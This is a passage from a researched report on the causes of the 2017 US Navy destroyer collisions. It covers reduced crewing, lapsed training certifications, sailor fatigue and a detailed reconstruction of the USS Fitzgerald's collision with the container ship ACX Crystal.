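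Moore and colleagues reported the Navy Manpower Analysis Center's view that a captain who chooses not to man a watch station accepts a risk, and that captains may accept more risk than the Navy should assign to them. When the Navy removed the lookouts from the manning requirement, it made that choice in advance for every ship in the class instead of leaving it to each captain. A captain who wanted lookouts in ordinary conditions then had to find the sailors from a crew sized without them.

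Nobody could say how much risk the smaller crews added. Moore and colleagues found that the Navy did not routinely measure how effective individual positions or watch schedules were, and had not quantified the risk built into its requirements. They thought that beyond some point extra people might even increase the risk, but without measurements the Navy could not tell whether a destroyer already had that many lookouts.

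For frigates, the Navy also lowered the mission requirements. In 2003, its statement of a frigate's required capabilities called for 17 officers and 198 enlisted sailors. In November 2006, a budget decision cut the crew to 14 officers and 173 enlisted sailors. In a later review, the Navy fitted the missions to the smaller crew by downgrading three types of warfare, including fighting surface ships and submarines, from primary to secondary missions. It also made the crew's maintenance work dependent on help from outside repair organisations.

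Operational commanders objected to the loss of capability. In April 2009, a second review restored the primary missions and raised the requirement to 17 officers and 192 enlisted sailors. The Navy had not approved the extra positions when Rodney and colleagues published their study that November. Neither they nor GAO reported a similar formal downgrade for destroyers, but destroyer crews said their ships had lost some of their ability to take on supplies at sea, with no change to the ships' official missions.

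### Reversing the changes

The Navy restored the lookouts in August 2018, a year after the collisions. According to *Spruance Improves Its Situational Awareness* (Lawrence-Reid, 2019), a new edition of the Navy's navigation manual required port and starboard lookouts on every class of ship. The destroyer Spruance had to coordinate three departments to staff the new watches.

The 70-hour workweek lasted even longer. After GAO's 2010 audit, the Navy agreed to study the workweek, starting with cruisers and destroyers, but it was still using the 70-hour figure in May 2017, according to Navy Times' *Overworked Navy ships still don't have enough sailors government watchdog report says* (2017). A 2014 Navy study had found that sailors were doing 90 hours of productive work a week, though *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (2017) notes that the Navy secretary dismissed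 the finding as self-reported.

In August 2017, Cordle proposed returning to 67 hours without waiting for another study. He estimated that this would raise a ship's requirement by about 4 percent, although the extra sailors would take a few years to arrive. The following month, GAO told Congress that the crew cuts of the early 2000s were "not analytically supported". This was harsher than its 2010 audit, which had made this criticism only of the changes to the model.

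The Navy finished reassessing the workweek in November 2018 and adopted a new one in January 2019, nearly 17 years after it introduced the 70-hour figure. GAO reported that the Navy adjusted the hours of productive work, created a separate component for individual training, and set aside more time for service diversion. GAO did not give the new number of productive hours, but it was presumably below 70, since training and service diversion now took up more of the week.

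## How overworked and overextended were the ships based in Japan by 2017?

GAO told the Senate Armed Services Committee in September 2017 that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired as of June 2017, the month of the Fitzgerald's collision, up from 7 percent in January 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review found a similar decline in the share of certifications that crews had completed, from 93 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016.

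Crews had less time to train and sleep because their ships were spending more time on missions and in the repair yard.

### Steady demand on a smaller fleet

The Navy had 333 ships in 1998 and 277 in 2017, but it kept about 100 deployed throughout. The share of the fleet deployed at any given time therefore rose from about 30 percent to about 36 percent.

The Navy can get more use out of a shrinking fleet by basing ships abroad, close to where it wants them. According to GAO, the Navy had 20 ships based overseas in 2006 and 40 in 2017. Most of the additional ships went to Bahrain and Spain. The number at Yokosuka rose only from 11 to 13, so the growing strain there came mainly from how hard the Navy worked each ship.

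The Seventh Fleet's cruisers and destroyers spent an average of 116 days under way in 2015 and 162 in 2016, a rise of 40 percent, according to the US Navy's Comprehensive Review. Some of the rise may only mean that fewer ships were in long refits in 2016, which lower the average. But demand was also growing. Commanders wanted destroyers for missile defence patrols, showing an American presence, exercises and experiments. The Pacific Fleet alone listed nearly 150 exercises a year.

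The Seventh Fleet had also stopped deciding in advance which of these tasks mattered most. It held no scheduling conferences after November 2016 and increasingly gave ships their missions at short notice. The review team found that "every task was a priority", so headquarters generally did not ask for ships from elsewhere when it ran short.

Repairs were taking longer too. The cruisers in Japan averaged 28 years old and the destroyers 21. After 2012, the workload of the Yokosuka repair yard grew by more than 15 percent and its capacity by only 10 percent. The Navy also kept interrupting smaller repairs to send ships to sea. It rescheduled, cancelled or shortened 10 of 18 planned maintenance periods in fiscal year 2016 and 6 of 16 the following year.

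The Navy put off some of the heaviest maintenance until a ship returned to the United States, which was supposed to happen after seven to ten years. By 2017, the Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain were long overdue for this work. At the House hearing on 7 September 2017 where GAO first presented its findings, Representative Rob Wittman, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said that the Fitzgerald had been in Yokosuka for well over ten years and the John S. McCain for more than 20.

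The condition of ships based overseas deteriorated faster than that of ships at home. GAO compared the average daily number of casualty reports, which crews file when equipment is degraded or out of service. From 2009 to 2014, that number rose from 13.5 to 29.2 for ships based overseas and from 15.5 to 26.2 for ships based in the United States.

### No period set aside for training

The Navy planned the time of its Japan-based ships very differently from that of ships at home. GAO compared the planned schedules for cruisers and destroyers:

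| Share of planned schedule | Based in the United States | Based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Sustainment | 36% | 0% |

During sustainment, a ship is back from deployment or waiting to deploy, and its crew keeps up its skills in case the Navy needs the ship. Navy officials told GAO that crews based in the United States completed all their certifications before deploying, with few exceptions. Crews in Japan trained whenever they could, at sea or in the short gaps between voyages, which Navy personnel called "train on the margins".

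The lack of a training period cannot by itself explain why so many certifications expired after 2015. Ships in Japan had no such period in January 2015 either, and 93 percent of their certifications were current. Crews could apparently find enough time to train between missions and repairs when both finished on time, but they lost that time as missions multiplied and repairs overran. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review counted 84 training events that Japan-based ships lost to operations.

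The Navy also compressed the certification process. A crew is meant to earn a certification in four stages: a check of the equipment, a review of the basics, hands-on training, and a final event in which it performs the required tasks. Before that, staff from the ship's squadron, the command directly above it, sail with the crew to check that it can navigate safely after a long repair period. For destroyers in Yokosuka, the squadron made this check on the first day of sea trials and the crew took its final navigation test at the end of the same trip, leaving only the days in between for training. The review team judged this arrangement ineffective. Three of the four ships that had accidents in 2017 had recently come out of major repairs with shortened navigation training.

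GAO had warned about the schedules in May 2015, before most of the certifications expired. It recommended that the Navy adopt a sustainable schedule for ships based overseas and assess the long-term costs and risks of basing them there. The Defense Department agreed to both, and later in 2015 it reported it had drawn up new schedules. When GAO asked again in August 2017, Pacific Fleet officials said the schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review and not yet in use. The department had not assessed the risks either.

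The department wrote in its 2015 response that the Navy was "well aware of the risk" of basing ships overseas and had accepted it to give regional commanders more presence, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO Criticizes U.S. Navy Training Policies*. But without the assessment, the Navy could not have known how much risk it was accepting, and the risk grew as the certifications expired.

### How a ship sailed with an expired certification

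A destroyer's surface warfare certification expired if a patrol took up the weeks in which the crew was due to renew it. This could happen when a regional commander asked for a patrol against missile attack and the Seventh Fleet sent a destroyer from Yokosuka. The certification could also expire if a repair overran or the ship was short of people.

The ship's captain then had to submit a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan to headquarters. According to the US Navy's Comprehensive Review, the plan had to explain why the crew could not certify, what the risks of sailing were, how the ship would reduce them, and when the crew would complete the certification. A ship might reduce the risks by borrowing experienced sailors or adding supervision. Headquarters was supposed to judge whether these measures were adequate before anyone decided to use the ship. The Seventh Fleet commander, who had operational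 control of the ships in the region, had authority over the decision to send it.

Almost all the plans for Yokosuka ships listed too little training time as the cause and later training as the remedy, which did nothing to make the coming voyage safer. Headquarters still relied on the plans when it assigned ships, and the review team concluded that the process had become an administrative acknowledgement that a certification had expired. The Navy had meant long lapses to be rare, but by 2017 nearly every ship in Japan had at least one expired certification and a plan to cover it.

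The review team blamed this partly on the command structure. In Japan, unlike in other fleets, the Navy did not separate responsibility for preparing ships from responsibility for using them. A commander short of ships therefore had a reason to accept a weak plan, and no independent organisation oversaw the certification process. The plans also made ships look available when their crews had not finished training, much as the personnel scores had made shrinking crews look full.

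The Navy cancelled all the plans in October 2017. The U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019) acknowledged that many ships at sea had been operating without the equipment and training that Navy instructions and good seamanship called for. Since the change, a four-star fleet commander must be notified before a ship operates outside the surface force commander's rules.

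### Did the expired certifications matter?

GAO documents showed that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the John S. McCain lacked six of ten, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). GantNews reported that a Navy official replied that GAO had focused on advanced warfighting certifications, and that the Pacific destroyers and cruisers had done better on those for basic ship operation.

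The official was right about navigation, since all four ships that had accidents in 2017 held valid navigation certifications, according to the US Navy's Comprehensive Review. But seamanship is also basic to operating a ship, and GAO found that eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers had expired seamanship certifications, GantNews reported.

However, even a current certification was weak evidence that a crew could avoid a collision. To certify in seamanship, a crew had to recover a person from the water and moor to a buoy, among other tasks. To certify in navigation, it had to anchor at a precise spot. The navigation course did not cover tracking and avoiding other vessels. Neither test measured whether the bridge and the combat information center worked together to track and avoid other vessels, except in poor visibility. Assessors relied heavily on checklists, so a crew could pass even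 if the two teams cooperated badly.

The more advanced surface warfare exercises required some cooperation between the bridge and the center, but the assessors did not grade it. All four ships' surface warfare certifications had expired nine to 17 months earlier. The US Navy's review team thought the long gap had removed any protection the exercises might have given against the weaknesses of the basic tests.

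The expired certifications are therefore better evidence that crews were missing practice than that they would have failed a collision-avoidance test. The problem also extended beyond Japan. One of the four ships, the cruiser Lake Champlain, was based in the United States and collided with a South Korean fishing boat in May 2017.

### Hours of work and sleep

Sailors in the 2014 Navy study were on duty for 108 hours a week, compared with the 81 that the Navy Standard Workweek allows, according to GAO. The total includes training and administration as well as 90 hours of productive work. It amounts to more than 15 hours a day, seven days a week, and leaves 60 hours for everything else. The standard workweek sets aside 56 hours for sleep alone. According to the study, the loss of sleep could encourage a poor safety culture.

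GAO did not report how many sailors the study covered or how it recorded their hours, and did not describe it as a study of ships based in Japan. The study is therefore only rough evidence of how many hours sailors on the Fitzgerald or the John S. McCain worked.

The US Navy's Comprehensive Review reported an analysis comparing sailors' actual week with the standard workweek. Sailors spent 29 percent more time on watch, 58 percent more on training and drills, and 64 percent more on inspections, assemblies and other administration. They spent 37 percent less time eating and 51 percent less on personal needs and free time, and they slept 28 percent less. Given the standard allowance of 56 hours, that is about 40 hours of sleep a week, or a little under six hours a night.

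The same percentages imply that sailors were off duty for about 57 hours a week, close to the 60 hours in the 2014 study. The agreement gives both figures some support, but they may come from the same data.

The review also had surveys of the ships based in Japan by the Defense Equal Opportunity Management Institute, which measures morale and working conditions in the armed forces. Sailors on 21 of the 22 ships reported exhaustion, high stress and lack of sleep. The surveys did not measure hours, but they suggest that tiredness was a complaint throughout the force rather than on one or two badly run ships.

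Vacancies added to the crews' workload. Between 2014 and 2016, the Navy moved all deploying ships to the same crewing targets. Ships in Japan had previously had a target of 95 percent for both fill and fit. Their fit target fell to 92 percent, which let the Navy put seven or eight more sailors of the wrong seniority on each destroyer. In 2016, crewing across the surface fleet began to fall below the new targets. Some classes of ship were short of 15 to 20 percent of the sailors in particular specialties.

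Commanders in Japan filled some of these gaps by borrowing sailors from ships under repair. They moved 49 sailors in certain specialties after 1 May 2017, and the review team found that many of the receiving ships could not otherwise have met deployment requirements. The borrowed sailors lost a chance to rest or take a course. Commanders often did not check whether a borrowed sailor was qualified on the new ship's equipment, which could differ even between ships of the same class.

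### What lost sleep does to a watch

A tired person can respond to most signals at nearly normal speed and then miss one altogether. These lapses become longer and more frequent as sleep loss builds up. They are worst in dull tasks that demand steady attention, such as watching a radar display where little changes.

A tired watchstander can overlook a vessel, put off working out how close it will pass, or hold on to a first impression of its course after the evidence has changed. These errors are more dangerous than reacting a second or two late, which rarely decides whether ships collide because large ships usually have many minutes to see each other. Fatigue can also make people less likely to speak up or to check what a colleague tells them, which weakens the main protection a large watch team offers.

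The US Navy's Comprehensive Review cited performance losses of up to 30 percent after one night of sleep deprivation and up to 60 percent during a second night of continuous mental work. These figures appear to describe people who had not slept at all, so they overstate the effect of a single short night. But a crew that sleeps under six hours a night for weeks builds up a sleep deficit that one good night's sleep does not eliminate.

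The timing of watches matters as well. The body clock lowers alertness before dawn, even in someone who is well rested, and makes daytime sleep shorter and lighter. A ship needs night watches, but it can give each sailor the same ones every day so that the body adjusts. Schedules of three hours on and nine off, four on and eight off, and six on and 18 off all repeat daily. A schedule of five hours on and ten off repeats every 15 hours, so a sailor whose first watch starts at midnight has later watches at 15:00, 06:00 and 21:00, and does not start at midnight again for five days.

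Fixed watches help only if the rest of the ship's day leaves time to sleep. A sailor who comes off watch before dawn gains little from a regular schedule if there is a drill at eight. The Lake Champlain had a fixed watch schedule when it hit the fishing boat, but the review team found that the ship's daily routine did not support that schedule. Watchstanders on the cruiser Antietam, which ran aground in Tokyo Bay in January 2017, described their sleep as fair to poor during the switch from life ashore to watches at sea. The review found fatigue or poor management of rest in all four of the 2017 accidents, including the two fatal ones.

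Crews were poor judges of their own condition. The review team described their belief that motivation and caffeine could make up for rest as unfounded optimism. Headquarters and crews in Japan also believed that a high pace of operations kept crews proficient. Operating a ship does build skill, but a crew that is always on a mission may repeat routine tasks without practising for an emergency, and may be too tired to learn much from them.

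### How commanders came to accept lower standards

The US Navy's Comprehensive Review concluded that pressure to meet growing demand had led commanders, staffs and crews to rationalize shortcuts. When a ship sailed without some of its training and completed its mission, the decision to send it seemed right, and headquarters found it easier to make the next exception. Over time, people came to see these exceptions as normal.

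Major collisions and groundings were so rare that a safe return was weak evidence that a decision had been sound, just as an accident-free trial had been weak evidence that smaller crews were safe. The review counted only 12 across the Navy's ships in ten years, four of them in 2017. A slow decline in accidents before 2017 further reassured leaders. In a 2013 safety briefing, senior leaders heard that training opportunities had no apparent correlation with the accident rate. The review team later re-examined the data and found that the analysis had been too elementary to support that conclusion.

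Captains had little power to refuse work. Crews, especially on ships in Japan, told the review team that their captain seemed unable to say no to a task, regardless of the effect on the ship. Headquarters left captains to carry out their missions with whatever precautions they thought appropriate, but most of the ships needed more time, and headquarters controlled the schedule.

Admiral John Richardson, then Chief of Naval Operations, put the finding more narrowly when he presented the review, saying that the pressure had led "those in command to rationalize declining standards", according to ExecutiveGov (2018). The review also included staffs and crews. It held that the leaders of the four ships had failed in their absolute responsibility to build capable watch teams, and it criticised headquarters for not recognising how the risks were accumulating. That criticism is hard to reconcile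 with the Defense Department's 2015 statement that the Navy knew the risks of basing ships overseas. Both could be true if leaders knew in general that the ships trained less but did not track how this affected each crew.

The Navy secretary ordered the Strategic Readiness Review, which looked for earlier causes and causes higher in the chain of command. It was broader than the Comprehensive Review and criticised the Navy's culture and the decisions of its most senior leaders, according to Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017). The review team included retired admirals, junior officers and defence experts, but no serving admirals. It considered the Comprehensive Review's findings and reached its own judgments, according to the US Navy.

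If the fault lay mainly with the ships and the headquarters in Japan, the Navy could correct much of it with better training, stricter certification and a clearer chain of command. But the Comprehensive Review partly accepted that officers in Yokosuka were coping with a shortage caused by decisions senior leaders had made over 30 years. It said demand in the western Pacific had exceeded what the ships in Yokosuka could supply, and that budget limits since 2011 had left the rest of the fleet unable to help. The review still expected commanders to recognise the risk and manage it.

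The Comprehensive Review also provided much more evidence that others could check than the secretary's review did. It published days under way, completed certifications and cancelled maintenance periods, which make its account of the ships in Japan easier to test than a broad judgment about three decades of leadership. Breaking Defense's *Reviewing the Navy's Strategic Readiness Review* (2017) criticised the secretary's review for including little data, though it noted that some readiness figures would have been classified.

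Neither review was fully independent of the people it examined. Admiral Phil Davidson oversaw the Comprehensive Review while leading Fleet Forces Command, which shared responsibility for preparing the Navy's ships. Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who co-led the Strategic Readiness Review, was Chief of Naval Operations from 2007 to 2011. The crew cuts took full effect in 2008, the same year Rear Admiral Quinn warned about them. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* called the review only "quasi-independent" for this reason. It found the review useful on the whole, but disappointingly noncommittal about whom to hold accountable.

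## What went wrong aboard the Fitzgerald?

The destroyer Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal at 01:30 on 17 June 2017, in calm seas and bright moonlight. The rules of the sea required the Fitzgerald to keep out of the container ship's way, and a junior officer on its bridge had pointed out the approaching ship about ten minutes before the collision. But the Fitzgerald did not slow down, and it began to turn away only in the last minute or so.

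The US Navy's collision report gives a timeline of decisions aboard the Fitzgerald. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Marine Accident Investigation Report* (2019) reconstructs the movements of the Fitzgerald and the container ship ACX Crystal, partly from the radar recording of another container ship nearby. Rear Admiral Brian Fort led an internal Navy investigation, and the Navy kept his report secret until Navy Times obtained it and described it in *Worse than you thought* (2019). The report was partly meant to prepare the Navy for lawsuits, so Fort had a reason to record the ACX Crystal's mistakes. His criticisms of the Fitzgerald are more credible because they went against the Navy's interest.

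### From Yokosuka into the traffic

The crew had to be back aboard by 06:00 on 16 June, and the ship left the pier at 11:30. It anchored to load ammunition, got under way again at 16:24 and practised helicopter landings until after 21:00. It then sent visiting training staff ashore by small boat, which took until about 23:00. The captain, Commander Bryce Benson, then left the bridge. The navigator and the executive officer, Benson's second-in-command, followed a few minutes later.

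The Fitzgerald was bound for the Philippines. The ship was originally going to sail at 16 knots (nautical miles an hour), but the night orders called for 20 knots for four hours to make time for engineering training, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board. The planned route also did not account for the area's traffic separation schemes, which divide ships into lanes by direction. The supervisors responsible for navigation did not know about the schemes or the flow of traffic to expect, so they were unprepared for the stream of merchant ships heading east across their path.

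Benson's standing orders required the officer of the deck to call him if another ship would pass within three nautical miles, or about 6,000 yards. The US Navy's timeline lists five occasions between 23:50 and 01:08 when ships came that close and nobody called him. The officer of the deck did call at about 00:30 to report four ships, and Benson gave no specific order in reply. Following the rule would have meant calling him about every 15 minutes, which would have given him good reason to return to the bridge.

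According to the Navy, the destroyer crossed about 650 yards ahead of another ship shortly before 01:10. Japanese investigators described what appears to be the same encounter, with a cement tanker, but put the distance at about twice that. The tanker's officer had flashed a searchlight at the destroyer seven times, then seven more, without seeing a response.

Fort thought it inexplicable that neither Benson nor his deputy was on the bridge. Benson had taken command only on 13 May, and this was his first voyage out of Yokosuka as captain. Some of the bridge team had never sailed through the area, or had done so only in daylight. But the Fitzgerald's captains were rarely on the bridge at night. During 78 days under way between February and May, the captain was there only four times between 22:00 and 06:00, according to Navy Times' *A warship doomed by ‘confusion, indecision, and ultimately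 panic’ on the bridge* (2019). Commander Robert Shu, who was captain for most of that period, told the newspaper he visited the bridge every night before going to bed.

### The last half hour

When two ships' courses cross, the ship with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead. The other ship should hold its course and speed so that its movements are predictable, but it must act if the first ship does not. By 01:00, the Fitzgerald was approaching three eastbound merchant ships on its starboard side, so it had to give way to all of them.

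At about 01:05, the officer of the deck saw two ships on radar, the ACX Crystal and a nearer container ship on a parallel course to its north. She expected to pass 1,500 yards ahead of the nearer one. The ACX Crystal kept disappearing from her radar display, so she could not tell how close it would come. At 01:17, she plotted a ship she took to be the ACX Crystal and again got a passing distance of 1,500 yards. The Navy could not establish which ship she had plotted, but the matching figure suggests it was the nearer one. She did not notice that the ACX Crystal had turned left towards Tokyo at almost the same time as she made the plot.

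The table combines the Navy's timeline with the distances and ship movements reconstructed by the Japan Transport Safety Board.

| Time | Nautical miles apart | Aboard the Fitzgerald | Aboard the ACX Crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 6.1 | The junior officer of the deck sees the ACX Crystal and reports that it will cross the destroyer's path | The ship continues on autopilot at about 18 knots |
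| 01:22 | 5 | The junior officer recommends slowing; the officer of the deck replies that this would complicate the traffic picture | |
| 01:24 | 3.9 | The ship begins a gradual 10-degree turn to the right to follow its planned route | |
| 01:25 | 3 | The officer of the deck notices the ACX Crystal closing fast | The second officer notices the Fitzgerald and expects it to give way |
| 01:27 | 2.2 | The officer of the deck orders a right turn, cancels it, then orders a left turn and more speed; nobody carries out the second order | The second officer flashes a signal lamp about half a minute later |
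| 01:29 | 1.1 | The boatswain's mate takes the helm and carries out the order | The ship begins to turn right |
| 01:30:34 | 0 | Collision | Collision |

According to the Navy, the Fitzgerald held a constant course of 190 degrees, slightly west of south. But the Japanese reconstruction shows the ship turning at 01:24, and it is probably right because it relies on recorded radar data. The turn may have made a collision more likely. The courses and speeds recorded just before 01:24 suggest that the Fitzgerald would otherwise have passed several hundred yards ahead of the ACX Crystal, which would still have been dangerously close. After the turn, the compass direction from one ship to the other hardly changed as they approached, which means they were on a collision course.

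Neither ship called the other by radio or sounded the danger signal of at least five short blasts. The Fitzgerald did not sound its collision alarm either, so the sleeping crew had no warning. The underwater part of the ACX Crystal's bow tore a hole about 13 by 17 feet next to a sleeping compartment with 35 sailors inside. Survivors estimated that the compartment was nearly full of water within 30 to 60 seconds. Twenty-eight sailors escaped and seven died.

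The crew performed much better after the collision than before it. Sailors in the flooding compartment queued for the ladder in water up to their necks, and two stayed behind to pull others out. Damage control teams limited the flooding, and the ship started back to Yokosuka under its own power. After the forward part of the ship lost power, one sailor steered from an emergency position near the stern for 15 hours.

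### How the watch should have tracked the ACX Crystal

To track another ship by radar, an operator or a computer records its position several times. The changes in position give the ship's course and speed, which the operator or computer uses to calculate how close it will pass and when. The operator also has to adjust the radar to remove clutter, the unwanted echoes that can hide ships. Officers and lookouts can check for danger by eye with a compass. If the compass direction to another ship stays the same while it gets closer, the two are likely to collide.

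At 01:20, the Fitzgerald and the ACX Crystal were getting closer by more than half a nautical mile a minute. A correct plot would have given the officer of the deck about ten minutes to slow down, turn or call the captain. The Navy's timeline shows that watchstanders repeatedly failed to work out the course and speed of nearby ships, even before they met the ACX Crystal.

Clutter on the poorly adjusted bridge radar hid ships two to three nautical miles away. The ACX Crystal was at about that distance between 01:25 and 01:27, when the officer of the deck was deciding which way to turn. Lookouts were watching only the port (left) side, although all three approaching ships were to starboard. After the optimal manning trials, the Navy had stopped requiring a lookout on each side in ordinary conditions.

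The watchstanders in the combat information center should have caught these mistakes, since they were also responsible for tracking nearby ships and warning the bridge. Fort found that the center had "zero communication" with the bridge before the collision. Its sailors told investigators they had had a quiet night. Fort thought the officer in charge had most likely spent the three and a half hours of her watch on paperwork.

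Navy Times reported that the officer of the deck did not consult the center because its watchstanders had given her bad information before. The state of the center's radars and the crew's knowledge of them gave her some reason to distrust it. But if she could not rely on the center, she had even more need to call the captain.

### Equipment the crew could not rely on

Many of the crew were inexperienced and had joined shortly after the ship left dry dock in early 2017, according to Navy Times' *The ghost in the Fitz's machine*. They had to learn on equipment that often did not work. The Fitzgerald's SPS-67 surface search radar was officially operational but had degraded, and watchstanders in the combat information center could not adjust it remotely because the controls were broken. Someone had covered a dead button with masking tape. The crew had requested new buttons 194 days before the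 collision.

The SPS-67 could track up to 50 vessels automatically, but the crew had turned this feature off because they believed it caused problems, so a petty officer in the center was tracking by hand. Fort testified that the petty officer pressed a button about 1,000 times in an hour to follow four or five vessels. This left the sailor little attention for deciding which ships were dangerous.

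It is unclear whether automatic tracking was faulty. A former officer of the Fitzgerald testified that it had malfunctioned at sea, but that technicians could not reproduce the problem in port. Technicians also told Fort's team that some reported faults were operator errors. One watchstander who complained that the radar would not pick up targets did not know how to make it do so, and others used the rain filter in dry weather. Because the crew did not understand the radar well, they could not tell equipment faults from their own mistakes, and they stopped using automatic tracking, which could have helped.

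The Navy's public report criticised the watch for not using the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which merchant ships broadcast their position, course and speed. But Fort found that the AIS laptop in the combat information center kept crashing, and that the crew could not move it because jostling a cable would cause a short circuit. The ACX Crystal was broadcasting at the time, and Japanese investigators later used its signals to reconstruct its route. With a working receiver, the Fitzgerald could have followed the container ship even while it was disappearing from the bridge radar.

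The electronic chart system was also unreliable. Technicians had taken parts from the set in the captain's cabin to keep the others working, and the unit on the bridge sometimes froze for several minutes. A repair visit in April 2017 would have addressed the problem, but the Navy cancelled it because a schedule change sent the ship to sea.

### A missing quartermaster

A chief quartermaster is a ship's senior navigation specialist, who helps the officers navigate safely and trains junior sailors. The Fitzgerald had not had one since early 2015, according to Navy Times' *Lack of a senior quartermaster contributed to Fitz disaster* (2019). The ship's squadron told the Navy's personnel command in 2016 that no active-duty sailor had filled the job one rank below for more than three years. Fort did find a quartermaster of that rank aboard who had qualified as assistant navigator, but he judged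 the sailor's knowledge poor.

The squadron had the same shortage on other ships and covered it by moving quartermasters from ship to ship. In its 2016 message, it called this "unsustainable". Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the Seventh Fleet until shortly after the second collision, later wrote that at one point five of 11 quartermaster positions were vacant. Meanwhile, some ships in San Diego had so many sailors that they left 30 behind on the pier.

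In January 2019, the Navy said it had 94 percent of the senior quartermasters it needed at sea and ashore. At sea, it had filled only 87 percent of its 255 positions, leaving it 33 short. The overall figure was higher because the Navy had ten more chief quartermasters ashore than it had positions for, and it acknowledged that those ten could not deploy. It had also added 59 senior quartermaster positions at sea since 2015, which made the later shortage look worse.

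A chief quartermaster, even if not on the bridge at 01:30, could have noticed beforehand that the planned route ignored the traffic lanes, and would have spent the previous two years training the ship's other quartermasters. The vacancy therefore plausibly contributed to the poor planning, but it does not explain why the officer of the deck failed to slow down or call the captain.

### Qualifications and knowledge

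About three weeks after the collision, Fort's team gave the ship's officers a surprise test on the rules for avoiding collisions. The 22 officers who took it averaged 59 percent. Only three scored above 80 percent, and seven below 50. The US Navy's report also called the officers' knowledge of the rules unsatisfactory.

Commander Sean Babbitt, the executive officer, refused to take the test because Fort had read him his rights. He told Navy Times that the crew had been busy with memorial services and had not been thinking about obscure questions such as the lights on a towing vessel. But officers on another destroyer, which Fort used for comparison, did about as badly, so grief and distraction do not fully explain the low scores, and the Fitzgerald was not unusual.

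The test is weaker evidence about the collision itself. The officer of the deck was one of the four who refused to take it, and officers can fail questions about towing lights and still know when to give way to a ship on their right. The bridge team's actions are more direct evidence. Its members had qualified for their watches, but they did not track the ships around them and usually did not call the captain when his orders required it.

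### A long day before the watch

The three officers on the bridge at the time of the collision had got up between 04:00 and 06:00 the previous morning. They took part in the day's training, had a break and went on watch at 22:00. By 01:30, 19 to 22 hours had passed since they got up. Fort found that the bridge team was tired and had not had adequate rest. Some sailors from the deck division had not slept at all before their watch.

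Fatigue could help explain why the officer of the deck kept believing that the ACX Crystal would pass safely, even after a colleague warned her. But investigators could not measure how fatigue affected her decisions, and she also had poor radar information.

The Navy's report blamed the ship's leaders for allowing the day's schedule to tire the crew and for taking no steps to reduce the risk. In a survey earlier in 2017, one sailor had written, "Your people are exhausted mentally and physically." Fort criticised Shu for not following up the survey with group discussions. Shu said that he and Benson had discussed complaints about the ship's senior enlisted sailor, and that the other comments had not concerned him.

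### The near miss in May

On 10 May 2017, a junior officer became confused by the traffic near Sasebo, Japan, and called Shu to the bridge. Shu set a course to pass behind a merchant ship and left the bridge. As the destroyer cleared that ship's stern, the junior officer discovered a second vessel on the far side. The officer sounded five short blasts and put the engines into emergency reverse.

Fort treated this as a near-collision and thought its causes would have been apparent if the ship's leaders had reviewed it. Shu told Navy Times that it was not one and that the team had reacted appropriately, but he confirmed hearing the five blasts and running back to the bridge, where he saw another ship behind the first. Even if the ships never came dangerously close, the watch had missed a vessel while concentrating on a nearer one. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the officer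 of the deck probably did the same on 17 June.

Benson was still executive officer at the time of the near miss and took command three days later. A review could have alerted him to the problem before his first voyage as captain. Junior officers and watchstanders also told Fort about other close encounters that nobody had reported to the captain.

### What the investigations concluded

The NTSB determined in 2020 that the probable cause was the bridge team's failure to take "early and substantial action" when the Fitzgerald had to give way. It identified several contributing factors:

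- poor communication and cooperation between the bridge and the combat information center
- Benson's insufficient planning for the hazards of the voyage
- the Navy's ineffective oversight of the ship's schedule, training and fatigue
- the ACX Crystal watch officer's late detection of the destroyer and insufficient action to avoid it

The NTSB also blamed the crew's fatigue and the Navy's practice of not broadcasting AIS signals, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Issues Final Report on USS Fitzgerald Collision*. Defense News' *National Transportation Safety Board faults US Navy for Fitzgerald collision* reported that the NTSB criticised Benson for not putting more experienced watchstanders on the bridge.

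The Navy's collision report largely agrees about the bridge team and fatigue, but it concentrates on the ship and its captain. It blames Benson's poor judgment for many of the decisions that led to the collision, though it says no single person was fully responsible. The Navy covered headquarters' shortcomings separately, in its Comprehensive Review. The NTSB, by contrast, included the Navy's oversight among the factors that contributed to this collision.

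The Japan Transport Safety Board attributed the accident to both ships, because each held its course and speed as they approached. It concluded that the Fitzgerald had not kept a proper lookout for the ACX Crystal, and that the ACX Crystal's second officer had relied on the destroyer to give way. It did not name fatigue, training or Navy oversight as probable causes. The NTSB put more emphasis on the Fitzgerald, which seems more accurate, since the destroyer had the first duty to act and its watch knew about the ACX Crystal much earlier.

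The investigations shared much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The Coast Guard conducted interviews for the NTSB, which also used Navy documents. The Japanese investigators relied on the Coast Guard and the Navy for events aboard the Fitzgerald. Their most independent evidence came from the ships' recorded movements and from the crew of the ACX Crystal.

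That evidence does show serious mistakes aboard the container ship. The second officer noticed the Fitzgerald only about five minutes before the collision, although an officer on the other container ship had recognised it as a warship ten minutes earlier. When the Fitzgerald did not give way, the second officer flashed a signal lamp, which does not count as the required warning signal, and waited more than a minute and a half before turning. His ship's orders also required him to call his captain, but he did not. But the Fitzgerald was harder to identify because it was not broadcasting AIS signals, which warships are not required to do.

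The ACX Crystal's owners agreed to pay the US government about $26.7 million without admitting liability, according to Navy Times' *Ship owners to pay US government for Fitzgerald collision* (2019). By then, the Navy had awarded about $533 million in contracts to repair and modernise the Fitzgerald. The two sums do not measure each ship's share of the blame, because the payment was a negotiated settlement and some of the contract money paid for improvements.

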